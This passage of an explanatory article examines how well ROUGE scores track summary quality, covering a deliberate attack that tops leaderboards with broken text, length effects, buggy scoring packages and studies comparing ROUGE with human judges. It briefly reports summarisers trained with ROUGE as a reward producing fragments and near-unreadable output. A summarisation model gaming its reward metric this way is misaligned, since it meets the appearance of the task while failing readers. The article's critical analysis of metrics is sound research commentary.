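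A filter for strings of symbols would stop that part of the attack, but the broken sentences are harder to catch automatically. Mu and Lim compared the grammatical relations in each output with those in the reference, but the attack scored 0.168, about the same as BART (0.170) and better than the pointer-generator (0.131). A grammar-correction program was more useful. It gave the attack 2.64, the worst score of the seven systems, while the others scored between 1.59 and 2.17. Both checks used only 100 articles.

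The attack was deliberate, and it doesn't show that any real summariser earned its score this way. Mu and Lim point out that most summarisers learn mainly by imitating reference summaries, so the attack doesn't make them less useful in practice. But it does show that a high ROUGE score doesn't guarantee good summaries, even when the score is averaged over 11,490 articles.

### An unreadable system in first place

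The attack also reached the top of a public leaderboard. CodeSOTA's *cnn-/-daily-mail* table, which is labelled as a dataset from Papers with Code, ranks an entry called "Scrambled code + broken (alter)" first for ROUGE-1, with 48.18 against BRIO's 47.78, and first for ROUGE-L, with 45.35 against 44.55. The entry is 18th out of 33 for ROUGE-2. Another copy, OpenCodePapers' *abstractive text summarization on cnn daily*, also ranks it first and has the attack's other version fifth. The entry has the same name and scores in both copies, so it was probably in Papers with Code's own table before that site closed, but the original page is no longer online to confirm this.

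The entry's name accurately describes what it is. The table ranks scores from papers, and this score came from one. A CodeSOTA listing of the same table marks the entry as "verified", which almost certainly does not refer to the quality of the summaries. CodeSOTA files the table under optical character recognition (reading text in images). Its separate summarisation table, *CNN/DailyMail*, ranks a different system, BRIO, first.

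Another puzzling leader in the same table is SumHiS, a 2024 extractive system. It ranks first on ROUGE-2 with 32.52, almost nine points ahead of BRIO, yet its ROUGE-1 is more than four points lower than BRIO's. Different scoring methods could produce this result, but the table doesn't show whether the methods differed.

### Longer summaries and higher scores

Researchers knew in the DUC period that ROUGE could be manipulated. In 2007 Jonas Sjöbergh described a summariser that picked words greedily, using a statistical model of which words follow which in the source. It scored high on ROUGE, but human readers would not have considered its summaries good.

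In a comment under hal's language-processing blog post *More complaining about automatic evaluation* (2008), a DUC 2007 participant described a milder case, an ordinary contest entry that added whichever sentence raised ROUGE most. It ranked in the top 10 on all three ROUGE scores, but 27th out of 30 when assessors judged whether the summaries avoided repetition.

A system can also gain points just by writing more. Nallapati and colleagues had adopted F1 for CNN/DailyMail so that longer summaries would not have an unfair advantage. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) tested whether this worked. They had four systems, including the pointer-generator and one that picked sentences at random, summarise the test articles at many lengths. For every system, ROUGE F1 rose steeply with length at first and began a gradual decline only at around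 100 words, well above the 56 tokens of an average reference. An extra word raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current score, which is also the cause of the fragments in reward-trained summaries.

Sun and colleagues then compared 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. Over that range, the ROUGE-1 score of randomly chosen sentences rose from 24.5 to 29.6, even though the choice of content did not improve. They proposed dividing each system's score by the score of random sentences of the same average length. The table gives six of their results, with scores converted to the 0 to 100 scale. TextRank extracts the sentences most similar to the rest of the article, and the last system compresses the sentences it extracts.

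| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 | Random sentences of that length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 36.3 | 28.8 | 1.26 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 1.40 |
| Bottom-Up | 55 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 1.52 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.33 |
| Extraction with compression | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |

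By this measure, the pointer-generator beats Lead-3, reversing the result See and colleagues reported. The compressing system moves from near the bottom of the 16 systems to third place. Bottom-Up does well by both measures, so its lead over Lead-3 did not come from summary length.

The ratio favours systems that write short summaries, because they can more easily beat random summaries of the same length by a wide margin. Longer summaries can also be more informative. In a pilot study on 60 news articles, systems with longer summaries were rated more informative, with a correlation of 0.96 across six systems. When Sun and colleagues raised the limit for summaries copied from the start of an article from 50 to 110 words, the informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7, and people found the longer versions only slightly more verbose. An increase in ROUGE that comes with longer summaries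 may therefore reflect a real benefit to readers, but it is weak evidence that a system chooses content better. A leaderboard with a column for length would let readers judge this. *NoticIA* (2024), which introduced a Spanish dataset of clickbait articles, reports average length beside ROUGE-1 for this reason.

### The same summaries with different scores

Two researchers can compute ROUGE for identical summaries and get different scores. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) examined how often this might have happened in published research. Grusky identified 2,834 papers that computed ROUGE among about 100,000 machine-learning papers, and checked whether each gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation.

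Only 20% of the papers either named their scoring software and settings, named software that has no settings, or came with complete scoring code. Just 5% listed their settings, and 35% named the software. Of the papers that named their software, 76% used a package that Grusky found to contain errors.

Grusky contrasts the 20% with psychology, where 39% of the studies in a large project were "reproducible". But the psychologists repeated experiments to see whether the results came out the same, while Grusky checked whether papers supplied enough information, without rerunning their code. A ROUGE score may still be correct even if the paper doesn't report its settings.

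Grusky tested how much the settings matter by using Lin's original program to score the same Lead-3 summaries of the CNN/DailyMail validation articles in different ways. The table shows how much each change affected the F1 score.

| Change in scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip word endings (stemming) | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Leave out common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
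| Give recall more weight than precision | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Report recall as if it were F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Ignore the breaks between sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| *Average difference between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming reduces related words to a common form, so that "storms closed airports" matches "storm closes airport" on all three words instead of none. Scoring with or without it is defensible, and it would do little harm to a ranking if every team used it. But it can distort a ranking when only some teams do, and Grusky suspects that about half of all published scores include it. Stemming changes Lead-3's ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average difference between the top five models, and by four times the attack's lead over BRIO.

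Grusky's reading of the code suggests that the scores of PEGASUS, SimCLS and BRIO were computed with stemming and those of T5 and BART without it. BART's developers apparently used a package called files2rouge when it did not stem by default. Its maintainers later changed the default, so repeating the calculation with a newer version gives a different score. If so, the 0.01-point gap between PEGASUS and BART on NLP-progress compares scores that were computed differently.

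When Fabbri and colleagues scored the models uniformly, T5 gained 1.27 points, about what stemming would add, but BART's score barely changed. Either stemming is only part of the explanation, or BART's original score already included it.

### Errors in the scoring software

Lin's program is old and awkward to run, so programmers have written many replacements and add-ons. Grusky tested 17 packages by scoring about 13,000 Lead-3 summaries with each and comparing each score with the one Lin's program gave. All but one had errors, and the correct one comes bundled with an incorrect one of the same name.

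A Microsoft package popular for scoring image captions gives recall 59% of the weight instead of 50%. Its version history suggests that a programmer confused two settings in Lin's program and took the value 1.2 from the wrong one. Grusky estimates that this mistake inflated the scores in hundreds of papers.

The problem varies more between packages than the count of faulty ones shows. Grusky counted a package as incorrect if any of its results differed from Lin's, even slightly. Google's rouge-score matched Lin's program in every test of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 without stemming. With stemming, 14% of its ROUGE-1 results were wrong, but the test did not measure by how much. Another common package had errors only because it always applied stemming, so its results were correct for anyone who wanted stemming. The test also used only one dataset and one very simple system, and the size of the differences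 could change with other texts.

To show how bad an error could be, Grusky looked for the scoring method that would give Lead-3 the highest scores on the test set. For the same three-sentence summaries, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.34 to 73.89, 26 points above BRIO. ROUGE-2 rose from 17.55 to 55.80, and ROUGE-L from 36.58 to 73.89. Grusky named this system Rogue-3 and put the explanation in an appendix, as a joke about papers that leave out such details.

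The explanation is that a package treats every character as a word, so its "ROUGE-1" counts shared letters. Any two English texts of similar length share most of their letters. For example, the paraphrase "flights were halted monday by bad weather" and the reference "the storm closed the airport on monday" have only one word in common, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 14.3. But 21 of their 35 and 32 letters match, which gives a score of 62.7.

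Naming the software would not have revealed this error, because the package passes its mangled text to Lin's original program. Grusky could truthfully have reported using the official software. A careful reader might have noticed that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were identical, which would be very unlikely for real summaries several sentences long. Grusky used the package's default settings, as other published papers had, but this is no evidence that their writers knew about the error. A team can publish an inflated score in good faith by copying a popular package's output into a table.

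### Attempts to reproduce published scores

Several teams have encountered these differences in ordinary work. Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) tried to recreate earlier results as part of their work on *CiteBench*, a benchmark for writing about cited papers. Switching from Hugging Face's scoring package to files2rouge raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about three points. They traced the difference to preprocessing, mainly stemming, which files2rouge applied by default and Hugging Face's package did not. In a GitHub discussion, another user reported a ROUGE-1 score of 34.8 from files2rouge and 33.5 from an earlier Hugging Face package on the same outputs.

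Aumiller, Fan and Gertz (2023), in *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, ran publicly available German summarisers and compared their scores with those the developers had published. Only one of five came within half a ROUGE point of its published score. The others ranged from five points worse to three points better. Aumiller and colleagues blame missing details, especially about which test articles the developers had left out. Exaggeration alone cannot explain the differences, since some models did better than their developers had reported.

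The choice of test examples can matter more than the scoring software. Many summaries in MLSUM, the main German dataset, are passages copied straight from the article, so a model can score well on them by copying. When Aumiller and colleagues removed these and other faulty examples from the test set, some scores fell by 20 ROUGE-1 points or more, even though the models hadn't changed.

Missing details also affect research on whether ROUGE works. *AllSummedUp* (2025) tried to reproduce published correlations between metrics and the human ratings in SummEval, which has several reference summaries per article. Its ROUGE results did not exactly match the published ones. The earlier paper had not specified whether its ROUGE scores used all the references or how it combined them.

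### Has anyone repaired the software?

The most widely used package, Google's rouge-score, has not had a new release since Grusky tested it. The version tested, 0.1.2, dates from 22 July 2022. It was still the latest in May 2026, when the package had about 797,000 downloads a week, according to *rouge-score*, a page on the package-health tracker DepScope. Anyone who installs the package in the usual way therefore still gets the stemming errors and the faulty default for ROUGE-L. The package also includes a second version of ROUGE-L, which matched Lin's program in every test without stemming, so users can avoid both problems by choosing that version and leaving stemming off.

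It is less clear whether the maintainers of the other packages have fixed theirs. Any fix would apply only to new scores. Leaderboards still contain scores from older papers, most of which do not give enough detail for anyone to recalculate them. Scoring every system's output with one fixed program would avoid these inconsistencies, but it would still have put Mu and Lim's broken sentences near the top.

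## How well does ROUGE agree with human judges?

Mu and Lim designed their attack to score well but read badly, so it can't show how often ROUGE is misleading for ordinary systems. To find out, researchers collect summaries from many systems, ask people to rate them, and check how closely the scores follow the ratings. The results of these tests, known as meta-evaluations, depend heavily on which systems are compared.

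### Two levels of correlation

Suppose *N* systems each summarise the same *M* articles. Let $x_i^j$ be the ROUGE score of system *i*'s summary of article *j*, and $z_i^j$ the human rating of that summary. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) describes two standard ways to compare them:

$$r_{sum} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\text{corr}_i\big(x_i^j,\, z_i^j\big) \qquad r_{sys} = \text{corr}_i\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_i^j,\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_i^j\Big)$$

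The summary-level correlation, on the left, compares the systems' summaries of one article at a time and then averages the results over articles. The system-level correlation, on the right, first averages each system's ROUGE scores and human ratings and then compares the averages. Summary-level correlation matters when a program chooses between summaries of one article, as in reinforcement learning. A leaderboard ranks systems by their averages, so its usefulness depends on the system-level correlation. This is usually higher because averaging cancels out much of the chance variation between articles.

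There are also several ways to calculate "corr". Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's tau considers only order, which makes it a natural choice for testing a ranking. It takes every pair of systems and counts the pairs that ROUGE and the judges put in the same order (*P*) and in opposite orders (*Q*). With *T* pairs tied only on ROUGE and *U* tied only on the human rating, the formula is:

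$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

If there are no ties, tau is (*P* − *Q*) divided by the number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means ROUGE does no better than a coin toss, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order.

Consider four imaginary systems:

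| System | ROUGE-1 | Judges' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 | 3.6 |
| B | 44.0 | 3.9 |
| C | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| D | 38.0 | 2.9 |

ROUGE and the judges agree on five of the six pairs and disagree about A and B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Pearson's coefficient for the same numbers is 0.95. ROUGE ranks A and B, the only systems within half a point of each other, in the wrong order, even though both coefficients suggest a good metric. The systems in each of the other five pairs are at least three points apart. The high overall correlation is therefore no reason to believe the developers of A if they present it as an improvement on B.

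### The DUC and TAC data

In early tests on single-article summaries at DUC, Lin found system-level Pearson correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between ROUGE and human scores, though two very weak entries probably helped to raise them.

At TAC, DUC's successor, assessors used the Pyramid method. They listed the facts in several reference summaries, gave more weight to facts that more of the references mentioned, and checked which ones a system's summary conveyed. They also gave each summary an overall rating, called responsiveness, on a 5-point scale. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) reports ROUGE-2's agreement with both measures for 2008 and 2009. Within each topic, the average tau was 0.45 with the Pyramid scores and 0.39 with responsiveness, which means ROUGE-2 ordered about 73% and 70% of pairs of summaries as the assessors' scores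 did. These figures can't be compared directly with Lin's, because they are summary-level and use a different coefficient.

A metric can rank systems correctly and still be misleading about how good their summaries are. In 2008 John Conroy and Hoa Trang Dang, who had both worked on DUC, warned against evaluating a summary's content separately from its linguistic quality. They found that ROUGE correlated strongly with responsiveness at DUC, but that the ROUGE scores understated the gap in responsiveness between people's summaries and the systems'.

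Peyrard lists three studies of DUC and TAC data that also disagreed about which version of ROUGE to use. In 2012 Karolina Owczarzak and colleagues recommended ROUGE-2 recall with common words kept in. A year later Peter Rankel and colleagues found that ROUGE-4, which counts runs of four words, performed well. In 2015 Yvette Graham found that ROUGE-2 precision with common words removed was best. Leaderboards instead adopted F1 scores for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

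### Agreement among the best systems

Rankel and colleagues also found that the correlation between ROUGE and human judgments fell when they looked only at the best systems, a result that matters more for leaderboards. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) points out that this happened even with systems far below the standard of 2020.

Peyrard worried that nobody had tested the metrics on summaries as good as those modern systems produce, since the TAC assessors had mostly read summaries that later systems surpassed. To get higher-scoring summaries, he used a genetic algorithm that optimised them for a chosen metric. He ran it with five metrics and obtained 160,523 summaries. He kept only those that beat LexRank, an older extractive system, on at least one metric, which left about 102 per topic.

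On the summaries that the TAC assessors had judged, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L gave similar rankings, with a tau of 0.53. On the high-scoring summaries their tau was −0.19, so a summary that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. The tau between ROUGE-2 and a metric that compares how often each word pair occurs also fell, from 0.89 on the older summaries to 0.28 on the high-scoring ones. Reporting several metrics therefore became less useful as scores rose, because fewer changes improved all of them.

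Peyrard's experiment shows that at least some of the metrics must disagree with human judges, but it can't show which metric was right because no one rated the generated summaries. His selection rule probably also exaggerates the disagreement between metrics. A summary that qualified through ROUGE-2 alone had failed to beat LexRank on ROUGE-L, so the rule favoured summaries on which the metrics conflict.

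In a reply, *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiments and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores, whether high or low. Peyrard had already rejected a narrow range as the explanation, because his high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the possible range of scores and the human-rated ones 35%. The two explanations have much the same consequence for someone reading a leaderboard, because the systems near the top have scores that are both high and similar.

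### REALSumm and SummEval

Two teams collected human ratings for modern systems in 2020, both using 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set. The two teams asked people to judge different things, and ROUGE agreed with the human ratings much more closely in one study than in the other.

Bhandari and colleagues built their dataset, REALSumm, from the summaries of 25 systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. They divided each reference summary into short facts, about 10 per article, and four online workers marked which of these facts they could infer from each system's summary. The researchers split one reference, about Bayern Munich's 6-1 win over Porto in football's Champions League, into 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won on Tuesday" and "Thomas Muller led the celebrations using a megaphone". BART's summary conveyed seven of the 13, so it scored just over half.

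This scoring method resembles DUC's coverage score. A paraphrase gets full credit, and a false statement or clumsy sentence lowers the score only if it obscures one of the listed facts. The workers were in effect measuring recall, and Bhandari and colleagues compared the workers' scores with the recall version of ROUGE. These conditions favour ROUGE, which measures much the same thing by counting words instead of facts.

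Under these conditions ROUGE-2 had the highest system-level correlation of the eight metrics, both for abstractive systems and for all 25 together. Two metrics that had been best on the TAC data did badly, so a metric's success on one dataset was a poor predictor of its success on another. One of the two, MoverScore, compares texts by numerical representations of their words. Among extractive systems its correlation was 0.74 at the summary level but only 0.05 at the system level, perhaps because the systems' averages were too close together to rank.

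The team then looked at only the systems with the highest human scores. In the mixed group, every metric lost its agreement with human scores as the group got smaller, and some correlations became negative. But among abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human scores however few systems remained. This is the best evidence that ROUGE can compare good systems, provided they are of the same type and only content matters. It also supports NLP-progress' decision to give extractive and abstractive systems separate tables. Bhandari and colleagues did no significance tests here because there were so few systems.

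SummEval, by Fabbri and colleagues, tests ROUGE against a broader set of qualities. Three experts rated summaries from 16 systems for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the system-level tau between these ratings and several automatic measures. The reference-based metrics had 11 references per article, whereas a leaderboard has one. CHRF counts shared runs of characters. The metrics in the last three rows use no references.

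| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Share of three-word runs not in the article | 0.03 | −0.57 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| Share of repeated word pairs | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.46 |

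For relevance, the quality that ROUGE should measure best, ROUGE-1 put about 71% of pairs in the right order. Counting repeated word pairs did slightly better, since systems that repeated themselves more got lower ratings. This is partly because the experts were instructed to mark down redundant summaries.

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 agreed best with the ratings for factual consistency, even though neither metric uses the source article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the systems copied long passages from the article, and copied passages are seldom false. The length of the copied passages predicted consistency better than any of the three versions of ROUGE in the table did. ROUGE was therefore probably measuring copying rather than factual consistency itself, so its agreement with the consistency ratings would weaken for systems that write more of their own sentences.

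### Systems half a point apart

All these correlations include pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart without a metric. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argued that researchers should test a metric the way they use it, and changed the usual method in two ways.

They first calculated each system's automatic score from all 11,490 test articles, as a leaderboard does, instead of from the 100 articles that people had rated. Chance has a large effect with only 100 articles, and the tau between automatic rankings from two random samples of that size would typically be 0.6 to 0.8. With the full test set, it is close to 1. The human ranking can't improve in the same way without more ratings, and its tau with a repeat of itself reached only about 0.8 to 0.85.

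Scoring the full test set made the estimates of ROUGE's quality more precise. With only the 100 rated articles, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's tau on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could have been anything from useless to excellent. Using the full test set narrowed such intervals by an average of 51% for SummEval and 16% for REALSumm.

The second change was to calculate tau only for pairs of systems with similar scores. To define "similar", Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 summarisation papers from 2020 and 2021 that presented a new system and tested it on CNN/DailyMail. They recorded the ROUGE-1 gap between the best two systems in each paper. The gaps ranged from 0.12 to 1.28 points and averaged 0.49. They then recalculated tau for pairs of systems no more than half a point apart.

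| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points | 0.08 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 ranked 73% of all system pairs in the same order as human judges on SummEval, and 87% on REALSumm. For score differences of the size that researchers usually publish, it agreed with the judges about 54% and 50% of the time, respectively. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that most of ROUGE's apparent success comes from easy pairs, such as systems 5 or 10 points apart. REALSumm's systems fall into clusters of low, medium and high ROUGE scores, about 5 points apart, and almost any metric could separate these clusters.

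Other metrics also did worse on close pairs. On SummEval, BERTScore's tau fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth, still well above ROUGE's. This advantage may depend on the method. Fabbri and colleagues had used the same expert ratings, but with 11 references and only 100 articles, and found a tau of 0.43 for BERTScore over all pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues' results for close pairs are uncertain. About 24 of SummEval's 120 pairs (20%) are within half a point, so a tau of 0.08 means roughly 13 right and 11 wrong. Even if the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.4 either way, and the true value could be as high as ROUGE's tau for all pairs. The human ratings may also be too noisy to identify the better of two very similar systems. If so, no metric could agree with them reliably. Deutsch and colleagues call their figures the best available estimates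 and recommend collecting more ratings, especially direct comparisons between similar systems. For now, there is very little evidence that a half-point gain means better summaries.

They also argue against dismissing the leaderboard altogether. Because tau over all pairs is moderately positive, repeated gains in ROUGE should lead to better systems in the long run, even if many individual gains are not real. They compare this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, in which many single steps go the wrong way but the average direction is right.

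Both claims can be true under a simple model. Suppose a system's human rating rises steadily with its ROUGE score, apart from a deviation specific to each system, and these deviations follow a bell curve. If a lead of half a point identifies the better system 54% of the time, then a lead of 5 points does so 84% of the time, and a lead of 8 points about 95% of the time. Under this model, the full 8-point rise on NLP-progress between 2017 and 2022 is much more trustworthy than any single step in it.

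The reasoning assumes that the deviations are unrelated to how a team raised its score. Training directly on ROUGE violates that assumption. For example, when Scialom and colleagues used ROUGE-L as a reward, ROUGE-1 rose but the summaries became almost unreadable. The model therefore supports trusting large gains only if they came from better summarisation rather than from optimising more closely for ROUGE.

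### Different references, different rankings

A CNN/DailyMail score depends on which reference summary the dataset contains. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether equally valid references would produce the same ranking. SummEval has 11 human-written summaries for each of its 100 articles. The team picked one at random for every article, ranked 20 systems using those references, and repeated this 100 times. They then calculated tau between each pair of rankings.

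| Metric | Average tau between two rankings |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 |
| METEOR | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 |

Switching to another set of reference summaries reversed the ROUGE-1 order of about one pair of systems in four. Some reference sets produced nearly identical rankings, while others produced almost unrelated ones. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed five to ten per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

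A leaderboard should be steadier than these figures suggest, because it averages over 11,490 articles instead of 100, so chance differences in wording are more likely to cancel out. A consistent difference in style would not cancel out, however many articles were tested. If one website's editors prefer short, clipped highlights, the scores on every article will favour systems that write that way.

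ROUGE can also rank systems consistently without ranking them correctly. On DUC summaries of up to 75 characters, ROUGE-1 gave almost the same ranking whichever reference the team used, with an average tau of 0.99. But the team had only four systems and no human ratings for that dataset, so they couldn't test whether the ranking was right.

### Summaries by language models

Most of the systems in SummEval and REALSumm date from 2017 to 2020. Casola and colleagues also collected ratings for four language models from 2024, using 48 documents in 12 genres from the GUMSum dataset. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the one-sentence summaries on the same four qualities as in SummEval. The table gives the ratings for two of these qualities, along with ROUGE scores calculated with five references per document.

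| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Relevance (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.02 | 19.12 | 4.07 | 4.42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 44.99 | 18.65 | 4.26 | 4.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.01 | 19.23 | 4.23 | 4.66 |
| Llama 3 | 43.51 | 19.96 | 4.09 | 4.71 |

GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 by two points but the lowest ratings for relevance and coherence, although it was rated highest for factual consistency. Claude was rated best for both relevance and coherence but had the lowest ROUGE-2. Four systems are too few for a meaningful system-level correlation, and Casola and colleagues didn't calculate one. At the summary level, they found that the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings, and less than they did for the older systems in SummEval. Adding references had improved agreement on SummEval, but here it made no difference or slightly reduced agreement.

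One reason may be that the four models received similar ratings, with averages between 4.07 and 4.82 on every quality. When all the summaries are good, small differences in the raters' tastes can outweigh the differences between the models. This limits every metric, but developers now face the same situation when they compare strong systems.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ROUGE and other metrics on seven datasets from five fields. In the paper's table, accuracy means agreement with the source, and coverage means how much of the important content a summary includes. The figures below are the tau values for ROUGE-1.

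| Dataset | Kind of text | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | news | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | news | 0.23 | not rated |
| QAGS-XSUM | news | −0.08 | not rated |
| TLDR | Reddit posts | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Arxiv | scientific papers | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| GovReport | government reports | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| PatentSumEval | patents | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The rows aren't all comparable, because each QAGS dataset contains the output of a single system. Its tau has to be calculated from individual summaries, which usually gives lower values. Even so, ROUGE-1 agreed poorly with human judges on accuracy everywhere except on the patents and on SummEval, where copying probably helped it. The table leaves out coherence, for which ROUGE-1's tau was 0 on SummEval and 0.08 on the Reddit posts.

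Nguyen and colleagues present these results as evidence about summaries by large language models, but most of the summaries are older than this description suggests. Six of the datasets date from 2020 to 2022 and include systems such as Bottom-Up and BART. Of the six systems in the patent dataset, only GPT-3.5 is a large, instruction-following chat model. The study shows that ROUGE's weaknesses extend beyond news, but it provides little evidence about the best models of 2026.

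The patents appear to be an exception. Nguyen and colleagues built this dataset themselves from 30 patents on communication and streaming technology, and three master's students in computing and engineering rated the summaries. The researchers argue that wording matters more in patents than in news, because replacing a technical term can change what the patent covers. One system, LongT5, turned "RIBS", the abbreviation for a way to synchronise radio signals, into "bribs coordination". A metric that rewards exact terms would rightly penalise that mistake.

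The explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves at most six systems, and the tau of 0.80 is not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues also don't specify whether they compared the summaries with human-written references or with the patents themselves. If they used the patents, a high score would mainly measure copying. BLEU also rewards exact terms, so it should have done well too if precise terminology explained ROUGE's success, but its tau with accuracy on the same patents was −0.80.

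## Have leaderboard gains been improvements that readers notice?

Deutsch and colleagues' results suggest that large gaps in ROUGE are more trustworthy than half-point ones. Researchers have checked particular gains by having people read, compare or use summaries from systems with known scores. The results differ between large gains that built up over several years, single steps up the leaderboard, and language models that were not trained on the reference summaries.

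### First on the leaderboard, last with the judges

Cochrane publishes reviews that combine evidence from many studies on a medical question. In a 2022 contest, systems received the abstracts of the studies behind a review and had to write the review's conclusions. A public leaderboard ranked the entries on reviews the organisers had kept hidden. It used ROUGE, BERTScore and a third metric that measures whether a summary reports the same direction of effect as the reference.

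*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) compared this leaderboard with human judgment. The study covered five entries and a baseline, leaving out entries whose summaries were barely readable. Two annotators with biomedical training judged the fluency of 597 summaries and whether each matched the reference on the patients, the treatment, the outcome, the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim. Five raters also made 452 comparisons between pairs of summaries, choosing the one that reflected the reference more accurately. Wang and colleagues combined these choices into a single ranking. Every number in the table is a rank among the six systems, and 1 is best.

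| System | ROUGE-L on the leaderboard | Raters' combined ranking | Fluency | Patients, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciSpace | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| ITTC-2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| LED-base-16k | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ITTC-1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| BART-large | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

SciSpace had the best ROUGE-L of the six, and the raters put it last. ITTC-2, second by ROUGE-L, was the most fluent system but the worst at reporting the direction of an effect, which in medicine can mean the difference between a treatment that helps and one that doesn't. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, the Spearman correlation between the ROUGE-L ranking and the raters' ranking is:

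$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 44}{6\times 35} = -0.26$$

Six systems are too few to prove much, however. About a third of random orderings would give a correlation this low or lower, and only a correlation above 0.89 or below −0.89 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation is negative only because of SciSpace, and among the other five systems it is +0.30.

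The choice of reviews matters just as much. On the leaderboard, the BERTScore ranking has a correlation of 0.77 with the raters' ranking, but this fell to −0.20 when Wang and colleagues recalculated the metrics using only the reviews that their annotators had read. The correlation for ROUGE, averaged over its three versions, became 0.03. The raters' ranking also changed when the team repeatedly resampled the raters' choices. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original.

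The results for individual summaries are more reliable because they cover nearly 600 summaries. ROUGE scores had almost no correlation with the annotators' judgments of fluency, content, direction and strength, with coefficients between −0.04 and 0.01. The annotators and raters compared each summary with the same reference that ROUGE used, which should have made agreement more likely.

Stock phrases may be part of the reason. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, far more often than in the human-written ones. The systems had mostly picked up such sequences, like "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", from the training references. A phrase like this produces matches whenever the reference has similar wording, but it also states a medical finding, which may be wrong for the studies being summarised.

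### Fewer errors, and one step backwards

*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) is the most detailed study of progress on CNN/DailyMail. Huang, Cui and colleagues ran ten systems, from early methods to BART, on 150 articles. Annotators then marked every error in the summaries and assigned it to one of eight types. Five types concern accuracy: unneeded content, missing key points, misrepresented facts, invented facts, and positive statements turned negative or the reverse. The other three are repetition, wrong word forms and wrong word order.

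Each error also had a severity, based on its type and the part of the sentence it affected. A critical error counted ten times as much as a minor one and twice as much as a major one. The weighted error total per word gave each system a score out of 100. On a sample of 20 documents, the annotators' scores correlated at 0.86 with one another.

The table gives ROUGE-1 for the same 150 articles. "False statements" adds together the misrepresented, invented and reversed facts.

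| System | ROUGE-1 | Unneeded content | Missing key points | False statements | Repetition | Errors per 1,000 words | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstractive* | | | | | | | |
| Basic neural network | 31.87 | 125 | 329 | 349 | 139 | 160 | 36.6 |
| Pointer-generator | 38.89 | 117 | 286 | 14 | 68 | 70 | 72.6 |
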